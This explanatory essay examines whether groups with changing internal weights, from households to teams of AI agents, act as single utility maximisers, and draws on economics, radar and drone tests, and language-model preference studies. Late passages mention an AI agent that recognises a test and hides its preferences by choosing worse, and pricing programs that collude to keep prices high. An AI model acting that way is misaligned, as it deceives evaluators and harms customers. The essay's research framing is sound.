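### Whether gaps must lead to losses

Wentworth and Lorell were partly responding to Thornley's proposal to make AI systems safer by using gaps in their preferences. An AI system with no preference between being shut down and staying on might not spend resources to bring about either one. The proposal would be of little use if these gaps tended to disappear.

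Thornley had already given two reasons to think they needn't. The first is that none of the theorems people cite for the coherence argument shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences will follow dominated plans. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes there are no gaps. The *complete class theorem* does mention dominated plans, but it also assumes there are no gaps.

His second reason is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid a money pump that targets them. Suppose somebody offers to swap an agent's painting for a violin, then to swap the violin for the same painting with a scratch on it. The agent prefers the painting without the scratch, but has no preference between the violin and either version of the painting. It might therefore accept both swaps and end up with a scratched painting when it could have kept an undamaged one. Thornley's solution is for the agent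 never to choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule keeps the violin. It isn't acting against its preferences, because it never preferred the scratched painting to the violin.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned this idea into a formal rule. At each choice, the agent may pick any plan still open to it that isn't worse than another open plan and wasn't worse than another plan earlier on. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it doesn't know what will happen.

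John and David did worse than they could have because they considered one offer at a time and kept what they had whenever they disagreed. If they followed Petersen's rule, they would compare whole plans before the first offer and discard the plan of keeping their vetoes. They could still use David's ranking throughout, which gives David an average of 3.44 and John 2.97, or John's, which gives David 3.06 and John 3.44. They could also use the contract that gives each of them 3.28. None of these three plans is better than another for both men, so the pair would still have no preference among them.

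In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences had no gaps. Petersen had discussed a similar worry in the article, with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily. In his reply, Petersen added that an agent with gaps might choose differently if it had the same choice again, so its first choice doesn't reveal a preference.

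Petersen also considered agents that face choices they hadn't foreseen. Their earlier choices can fill some of the gaps in their preferences, but never all of them. Suppose an agent can compare any two meals or any two books, but never a meal with a book. Its past choices might rule out everything except the best meal and the best book, but they could not require it to pick one over the other.

Gaps can remain in a pair's preferences without showing in their behavior. If John and David can choose plans at random and they agree on the probabilities, then by Critch and Russell's result every plan that isn't dominated maximizes some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. A pair who followed Petersen's rule would therefore act as if they had one utility function for as long as the plan lasted, although their preferences wouldn't determine which one. Bales similarly notes that Thornley asks how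 an AI system would actually decide, whereas he himself asks only what model would predict its behavior. He suspects that the money pump argument against gaps succeeds for his purpose.

Bales still rejects step 1 of the coherence argument because of the condition that small changes in probability never abruptly flip an agent's preferences. An agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of a particular disaster, however tiny, breaks this condition. It might pay far too much for safety, but it doesn't suffer a sure loss, because it gets something it wants for its penny.

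### Vetoes and moving weights

A veto committee keeps the status quo when its members can't agree on a change, but a couple with £100 to spend on coffee and tea will buy something even if they disagree, and they won't simply default to last month's basket. At any given moment, their Pareto weight ranks all the baskets they could buy, so their preferences have no gaps, but the ranking changes when the weight does.

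Thornley's rule doesn't protect a household like this. The couple who gave a dealer coffee for tea in January and tea for coffee in February ended up with less of both. Under the rule, they should have refused the second trade, because both partners like the result less than never having traded. But if they had refused, A would have gotten nothing in return for the coffee A gave up in January. A also had more influence in February, so the household strictly preferred to trade. To follow the rule, it would have had to act against its current preferences, which the rule never requires of an agent whose preferences stay the same. Petersen, too, lists stable preferences among the conditions he uses in some of his proofs.

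The argument from contracts applies to households, because both partners would gain from an agreement to keep the weight constant. The household can therefore be defended as a counterexample only by claiming that the partners can't bind themselves to such an agreement, not by appealing to Thornley's and Petersen's work.

Financial markets, Wentworth's other example, resemble households in that the distribution of wealth among traders plays much the same role as the Pareto weight. But each trader can refuse a trade. The coffee and tea couple accepted a trade in January that made A worse off, and a trader in A's position would have refused it.

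Elected governments are more like households. Bales points out that one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X, even if each has consistent preferences. This is like a couple who take turns as dictator. Democracies compete with other countries for money and military power, and many have done well, so Bales concludes, as he did for company boards, that the inconsistency can't do much harm overall.

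### Members who disagree about the facts

The argument from contracts also assumes that the members agree on the probabilities. If they disagree, a changing weight can be efficient, as it was for the couple who bet on the football, and Critch and Russell show that efficiency usually requires the weight to change.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color.

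If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 90% of 30, or 27, so both prefer this plan. But no fixed weights can produce it. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot will cut the cake in half whatever its color. If her weight is higher, the robot will always give her the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob will always get it. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of the options tie, but one person still expects less than 27.

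When the robot sees the cake, it needs to multiply each person's weight by the probability that they had given to that color. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and cutting it in half scores 20, so she gets it all. If she and Bob had each been only 60% sure of their color, giving her the whole cake would have scored 18, and the robot would have cut it in half.

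This is the same arithmetic as updating probabilities on new evidence. The robot acts like a single agent who isn't sure whether Alice's beliefs or Bob's are correct, and who wants to please whichever is right. So it still maximizes one expected utility, though an odd one. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) published a version of this result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

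This might explain some of the changing weights in real households. In Lise and Yamada's Japanese data, the weight moved toward a partner whose pay turned out better than expected. An efficient plan would move the weight in the same direction if people tend to be more optimistic about their own careers than their partners are. To test this, researchers would need to know what each partner had expected. The explanation also requires that the couple agreed on such a plan in advance and that whoever turned out to be wrong accepted the result, which Critch and Russell mention as a problem for contracts in general.

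### Members who don't trust the merged agent

Some researchers object that an agent which maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities has no way to respect each member's interests separately. Suppose Alice and Bob each get utility in proportion to how much cake they have. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and a tiny bribe could persuade it to give everything to one of them.

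Alice and Bob could agree to toss a coin, but the merged agent couldn't prefer the toss to both possible results, because its expected utility from the toss is the average of its utilities for those results. Whoever lost would also have a strong reason to break the agreement. Since Alice and Bob can't foresee every decision when they choose the weights, merging is risky for both.

Part of this objection is easy to answer. If Alice's utility is proportional to how much cake she gets, a half chance of all the cake is worth as much to her as half the cake for certain. If each extra slice is worth less to her than the one before, and the same is true of Bob, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities will usually divide the cake between them. Any way of merging that isn't equivalent to maximizing such a sum gives up a gain they could have shared.

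The harder problem is trust. Alice can gain by exaggerating how much she wants cake, and if Bob gives her control in return for a promise to consider his interests, she may have no reason to keep that promise. They may both prefer a procedure that gives each of them a reason to play fair, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose, even if the result is sometimes slightly inefficient. Some Americans in the pension survey made this kind of choice when they gave up their employer's money to keep their savings in their own name.

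AI systems might find it easier to trust each other. Two programs could jointly build a successor, watch each other do it, and then hand their resources over to it. But this works best if each program's goals are written plainly in its code. A neural network's goals are much harder to check, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody can easily interpret.

### How much pressure there is to merge

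In the pizza example, the contract raised each person's average utility only from 3.23 to 3.28, so John and David might not bother to write one. But Wentworth and Lorell observe that the members of a group don't have to write the contract themselves. A designer could build it in, or training that rewards better results could produce the same behavior. This makes their argument more worrying for AI systems than for couples.

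Bales thinks the pressure on AI systems to become fully consistent is weaker than people assume. Con artists and bullies rarely exploit circular preferences. They use lies or threats, which work just as well on a consistent agent. Making a system more consistent also takes effort that developers could put into something else, such as teaching it to understand the stock market.

A system with inconsistent preferences might not want its successor to be consistent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its replacement. A consistent replacement could not have all three preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. The replacement would then pay to swap C for A, which the original system would consider a change for the worse.

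Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often encounter, though it may not bring them very close.

### What alignment researchers found in economics

Two alignment researchers searched the economics literature for conditions under which a market acts like a single agent, and their notes cover two main results. W. M. Gorman (1953, 1961) worked out when a group's purchases depend only on its total income, however its members divide it. In general, this requires everyone to spend an extra pound in the same way. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask when the weighted average of people's utilities can be written as the utility of one agent who cares only about the group's totals. They find that this requires each person's utility to be linear in what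 they receive, a severe restriction under which a tenth apple is worth as much as the first.

The researchers decided that neither result helped much. Each assumes that the group's utility function has a particular form, so a group that doesn't meet the condition might still have a utility function of another form.

Their notes don't discuss tests on households, which come closer to what they were looking for. If a group's purchases violate Slutsky symmetry, no fixed utility function over those purchases can explain them. Chiappori and Ekeland also worked out how an efficient group can respond to prices when it has no such function. These results cover only what a group buys at given prices, but economists have already applied them to real data.

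### Whether everything maximizes some utility function

Someone could reply that the household does have a utility function, as long as we describe its options in enough detail. Perhaps it values 70 units of coffee highly in months when A earns more, but less so in months when B does. As Bales shows, this trick works for any agent, because we can assign positive utility to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else, so that it maximizes utility by definition.

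But then, as with Bales's fruit swapper, we can't infer from the fact that an AI system maximizes utility whether it will seek power or resist being switched off. Bales thinks we can use the coherence argument to make predictions only if we limit which utility functions count, for example to fairly simple ones. We would then need to know what kinds of goals AI systems are likely to have, but the argument was attractive mainly because it seemed to require almost no information about them.

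A better version of the reply is that consistency is a matter of degree. Less consistent agents take longer utility functions to describe, so only fairly consistent agents have short ones. This makes the claim meaningful again, but a couple with a changing weight is hard to place on that scale, because two ordinary utility functions and a rule for the weight may describe the couple quite briefly. We could combine all three into one long function that depends on dates and paychecks, but it would predict nothing about the couple that the collective model doesn't.

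A system with one utility function also doesn't have to behave like Omohundro's chess robot. A trading program's utility function could assign value to profits only if the program has never broken the law to get them. The program would maximize expected utility and nobody could use it as a money pump, but it would turn down illegal ways to get more money or computers, even if they would increase its profits.

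## What household-style tests can show about AI systems

Researchers could learn what a real group of machines does by recording its choices and testing them as economists test a family's spending. Engineers have begun to do this with simulated radars and drones.

### Radars and drones

*Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) considers several radars tracking a target, such as an aircraft. The radars share a limited supply of power, and each has its own utility function for using it. The target tries to determine whether the radars are coordinating, which the paper defines as dividing the power Pareto efficiently.

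They adapted the revealed preference test that Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen developed for households. The radars' signals replace purchases, and the target's maneuvers replace prices because they change how much of the shared limit each kind of signal uses. The target measures the radars' total output and part of what each radar emits. The radars pass if the rest can be assigned among them so that each radar's choices fit a utility function.

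Snow and colleagues simulated three radars over ten rounds, and the radars passed the test when they divided their power efficiently. Only 5 of 100 sets of randomly generated signals passed. Each radar's signal had two components, which are like two goods. A couple buying two goods could never fail the test if economists saw only their total purchases, so seeing part of each radar's output makes the test much more demanding.

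Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, applied a household-style test to several drones trying to stay hidden from a radar. The drones' shared budget is a limit on how precisely the radar can track them on average. The radar measures every drone's maneuvers with some error, so the researchers added a procedure that limits the risk of wrongly rejecting an efficient group. In their simulations, the test recognized efficient drones at every level of error they tried, but it became more likely to accept randomly moving drones as the errors grew.

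### What the drone test establishes

Snow and Krishnamurthy state a theorem that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that some set of utility functions, with *fixed* weights, explains the drones' choices in every round. A group that met this condition would not only avoid waste but also maximize a single utility function.

The second is the condition that their test checks. For each drone, and for every pair of rounds s and t, there must be numbers u and λ, with λ above zero, such that

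uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of choice s − cost of choice t, both at round t's prices)

Here uₜ is the drone's utility in round t, and λₜ is how much a slightly larger budget would raise that utility.

A group can meet the second condition without meeting the first. The test lets the ratio between two drones' λs change from round to round. Fixed weights would keep this ratio the same in every round, just as a couple with a constant weight keeps the same ratio between the value of a pound to A and its value to B.

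One example of the difference is the couple who bought 20 units of coffee and 40 of tea in January, then 40 of coffee and 20 of tea in February. We can treat the couple, A and B, as two drones. A's choices fit the inequalities if A's λ in January is at least twice A's λ in February. B's choices fit if B's λ in January is at most half B's λ in February. Both conditions can hold at once, so the couple passes. But no fixed weights can explain their choices, which would contradict each other if one person had made them.

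The mismatch probably comes from the proof, which Snow and Krishnamurthy take from the radar paper, where the weights may differ from round to round. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the same inequalities and also lets the weights change. So a group that passes the test has behaved like an efficient household, which may or may not act as one agent. To test for fixed weights, a researcher would also have to require that the ratios between the λs stay constant.

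The test also doesn't show that the drones are coordinating in the ordinary sense. Because the radar measures what each drone does, the inequalities apply to each drone separately. Drones that never communicated would pass if each had its own share of the limit and used it well. They would also be Pareto efficient, like two strangers shopping in the same store. Each stranger buys what they like best with their own money, and because they face the same prices, they can't both gain by swapping afterwards.

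### Whether a language model has one utility function

Other researchers have tested single AI systems, mainly the language models behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers, allowing for some randomness.

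Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, the preferences among three outcomes ran in a circle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

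Another of their results is less favorable to the idea that larger models are becoming consistent. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later. GPT-4o discounted the future steeply over the first few months and more gently after that, a pattern called *hyperbolic discounting*. This pattern fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Someone who discounts this way might prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, but a year later prefer $1,000 at once to $1,100 in a month. The couple who kept changing their holiday booking had the same problem. Averaging many people with different degrees of patience produces a similar pattern, so models might pick it up from text written by many people. This explanation is speculative, and the models were answering hypothetical questions, not carrying out plans.

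In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They asked models to choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated statements, repeating each pair 20 times. If a model is consistent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often.

Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences had no dips. Some models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, which developers call *reasoning*, and this usually helped:

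| Model | No dips, reasoning off | No dips, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Size did not reliably help. The medium-sized GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A sequence fails the second test if the model's choices dip even slightly at any of six steps. If dips were independent, a dip at about 8% of steps would produce the average pass rate of 59.5%. When Ajayi and colleagues compared two versions of the same outcome directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So these models were fairly close to having one utility function, as most of the Canadian and Russian couples were.

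The ranking of models is also less certain than it appears in the table. A model that chooses the same way at all seven steps passes, even if it ignores the improvements. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices also changed unusually little from one version to the next. Developers have released newer models since both studies, which may behave differently.

### Training a model to be consistent

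*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using economists' tests to train language models as well as to check them. The procedure is to make up a set of choice problems, ask the model to answer them, and calculate a penalty for inconsistent answers. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the test only compares the model's answers with each other.

One of his penalties uses the generalized axiom of revealed preference and measures how far we would have to shrink the model's budgets to remove the contradictions. In the example of the couple's January and February baskets, each month's alternative cost 80% of what they spent. The contradiction goes away if we count an alternative as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget, so the couple's score is 0.8 and their penalty is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's average score was above 0.997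 in each of four kinds of decision. But each problem had only two goods and there were few budgets, which makes contradictions harder to find.

He suggests two other penalties, one for probabilities that would let a bettor win money from the model whatever happened, and one for choices that no combination of beliefs and tastes could explain. He stresses that a model could score perfectly on all of them and still have terrible goals.

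If developers adopted this proposal, AI systems would be under pressure to become consistent even if nobody tried to exploit them. That would support step 2 of the coherence argument in a way that has no parallel in households. This is an inference, since Andrews discusses the penalties as a tool, not as a prediction about how AI will develop.

The penalty could also fall on teams that waste nothing. If developers applied it to the total purchases of two agents who work for different people, any shift in influence between the agents that was large enough to create a contradiction would trigger the penalty, even if each agent was consistent. Developers could avoid this by checking each agent separately.

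A single model may have a similar problem. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen, which found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent. He recommends keeping the role fixed during each test, because it isn't clear that a model should make the same choices in different roles.

### An AI system with two sets of preferences

*A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) models an AI system that chooses on behalf of a user but may have its own preferences. The system chooses as the user would with probability α and otherwise follows its own preferences. Under either set of preferences, the probability of picking an option is that option's utility divided by the total utility of all available options.

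Suppose α is one half. The user's utilities are 3 for tea, 1 for coffee and 6 for cake, and the AI system's are 1, 3 and 1. The chances of each choice are then:

| | Tea or coffee on offer | Tea, coffee or cake on offer |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | 75%, 25% | 30%, 10%, 60% |
| AI system's own preferences | 25%, 75% | 20%, 60%, 20% |
| What the AI system actually chooses | 50%, 50% | 25%, 35%, 40% |

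Adding cake doesn't change the ratio of tea to coffee choices under either the user's preferences or the AI system's own. The user still picks tea three times as often as coffee. But in the bottom row, tea and coffee are equally likely before cake is added, and coffee is more likely than tea afterward. This happens because most cake choices occur during the half of the time when the system follows the user, and they mainly replace tea. An observer who assumes the model is right can infer from this shift that the system's choices reflect two sets of preferences.

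If the observer has also seen the user's own choices, they can work out α and both sets of preferences from the shift. If the observer has seen only the AI system's choices, and there are at least four options, they can almost always work out the two sets of preferences, but not which set is the user's. A system that follows its user 90% of the time looks the same as one that follows its user 10% of the time if the two sets of preferences are swapped.

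α resembles a Pareto weight, but this system doesn't compromise. It is more like a couple who toss a weighted coin to decide who chooses. As with the couple whose shares depended on a coin toss, both sides might prefer a steady division, so a system like this could be wasteful even though α never changes.

### Whether teams of AI agents waste anything

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested language models as buyers and sellers. In 160 tasks, agents negotiated over goods and services such as apartment rentals and food deliveries by exchanging messages and proposing contracts. The contracts covered the price and other terms, such as the length of a lease. Each agent knew what the terms were worth to its own side but not to the other.

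Suppose a longer lease is worth £300 to a landlord and costs a tenant £100 in lost flexibility. If they agree on a short lease, they lose £200 that they could have shared by choosing the long lease and lowering the rent. Liu and colleagues set values like these themselves, so they could see the waste directly, much as the pension researchers could calculate the match that couples missed.

The agents usually reached a deal, but even the leading models missed trade-offs that would have benefited both sides. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100 on an overall measure that also rewards quick agreement. Scores averaged 5.7 points lower in markets with several buyers or sellers than in those with one buyer and one seller.

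These results don't provide a counterexample to the coherence argument. In this setup, a pound is worth the same to both sides, so an efficient pair would choose the terms with the highest total value and use the price to share the gains. As in Becker's family, bargaining power would affect only how they split the money. An efficient pair would therefore choose every term except the price as a single agent would. A pair that settles for a worse contract is following a dominated plan.

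The agents also had a harder task than most couples, because they were strangers with opposed interests and hidden information. They may have missed good contracts because they couldn't work out what the other side wanted.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and agents programmed to maximize their gains in the same trading game. The language models accepted most offers, the programmed agents rejected many, and people made concessions to be fair. Groups that behaved this differently could still have similar total gains, so a group's total alone may not show how it makes decisions.

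### A test for a team of agents

None of these studies varies the balance of influence inside a team and measures how the team's choices change, as the Macedonian experiment did with households by paying either mothers or fathers. Researchers could do this roughly as follows.

Two people share a workshop, and each has an AI agent with written instructions about what its owner wants. The agents have £1,000 to spend on tools, materials, storage, lighting and heating.

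1. Run each agent alone with the whole budget, to check that it buys what its instructions imply and that its purchases are consistent. These runs play the part of the single people in the Canadian and Russian studies.
2. Put the agents together and choose at random which one holds the budget. Keep the total, the prices and the instructions the same. If the team's purchases change, it isn't pooling its income.
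3. Separately, choose at random which agent makes the first proposal. If both changes work only by shifting one Pareto weight, their effects should be proportional across all five kinds of purchase.
4. Vary the prices and check for Slutsky symmetry. Five categories are the fewest that could also reveal a violation of the collective condition.
5. Use the owners' instructions to search for a different set of purchases that both owners would prefer.

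The results of steps 2 and 3 might look like this:

| | Tools | Materials | Storage | Lighting | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's agent holds the budget | +£40 | −£10 | −£30 | 0 | 0 |
| A's agent proposes first | +£20 | −£5 | −£15 | 0 | 0 |

This team passes the proportionality test because every effect in the second row is half the one above it. A team that passes might still be wasteful, as Naidoo showed for couples, so step 5 is needed.

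A language model's answers can change when the wording of a question changes, so the team might buy different things just because the budget is described differently. Researchers could measure this by making a change that shouldn't matter, such as renaming the account that holds the money. The effect of moving the budget would have to be clearly larger than the effect of that change.

The test could be repeated far more often than a survey of families. If the share spent on tools typically varies by 5 percentage points between runs, about 400 runs with each budget holder would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one point. The result would apply to that pair of agents, not to AI systems in general.

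Researchers could also extend the test over time by alternating which agent holds the budget while prices stay the same, and letting a dealer offer trades like the ones that left the coffee and tea couple with fewer drinks. They could then give the agents a way to make binding agreements. Wentworth and Lorell's argument implies that the agents, or whoever trains them, would use it to keep the balance between the two owners constant. If teams rarely did so even when the losses were large, that would be evidence against the argument.

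A capable system might behave differently because it is being tested. Krishnamurthy reports that a radar can hide its utility function well from an observer by making slightly worse choices. An AI agent that recognized the test could presumably do something similar.

### Too many parts and too few choices

These tests work only if researchers know how many members the team has and see enough of its choices. Suppose they see only a ten-agent team's total purchases in each of ten rounds. Every possible record would count as efficient, because a different agent could have been in charge each round, as in the household of three whose members took turns.

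For a team of separate agents, a good remedy is to record what each agent asks for and receives. This is harder to do inside a single neural network, because researchers have not agreed on how to divide a network into parts with preferences. A researcher who is free to invent the parts can always invent enough of them to explain the network's choices. A claim that a network is an efficient group of "subagents" therefore has little content unless someone first identifies the parts by some other method.

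### How much AI systems resemble households

The entries for AI systems in this table are inferences from how people build them, not experimental results:

| | Married couple | Agents working for different people | Parts of one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we tell the members apart? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Can a member leave? | Usually | Its owner can withdraw it | No |
| Do they bargain? | Yes | Yes, often in plain language | Unknown |
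| What might keep influence constant? | Trust, law, custom | Contracts, code they can inspect | Training on one objective |

The parts of a single network are the least like a household. Training adjusts the whole network to raise a score, and the parts can't refuse or threaten to leave, as household members can. If some parts worked toward speed and others toward accuracy, training would tend to settle on whatever balance scored best. Training could therefore serve the same purpose as a binding agreement, without requiring trust between the parts.

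That balance might hold only in situations like those in training. Wen's finding about roles suggests that a change in instructions can disturb it. Ajayi and colleagues found that models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion and most consistent about protecting life and species. They suggest the models may be reproducing disagreements among the people who wrote the training text. If so, a model might behave a little like a family whose members take turns answering, but we can't tell from the study's data whether this is happening or the models are making ordinary mistakes.

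Agents that work for different people are much closer to a household. They have separate goals and share some resources, and neither owner has to accept a bad deal. They may also be better than couples at keeping promises. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code before they act. One agent could then cooperate only if the other's code showed that it would cooperate too, which would give both a reason to keep their word even if they never met again. This works only if the code reveals what an agent will do, which is hard to tell from a neural network.

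Other differences make waste more likely. Hadfield and Koh note that an owner can gain by choosing an agent that is less eager to reach a deal. If every owner does this, many good deals will fall through, and they may all end up worse off. The partners who both worked extra hours to gain influence made the same mistake. AI agents might also change their preferences during a negotiation, either by choice or because an owner reprograms them. Household tests assume stable preferences, so such a change could look like a shift in influence.

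An efficient team isn't necessarily good for people outside it. Hadfield and Koh cite studies in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices high without being told to work together. This can be efficient for the sellers, because any price cut that helps one may hurt another, but their customers pay more.

The pressure to remove waste probably depends on who owns the agents. A company that runs both agents bears all the losses from a bad agreement between them, so it has a reason to train them together until they act more like a single agent. When the agents belong to different people, each owner mainly wants a better deal for their own side, and no one may be responsible for making the pair efficient.
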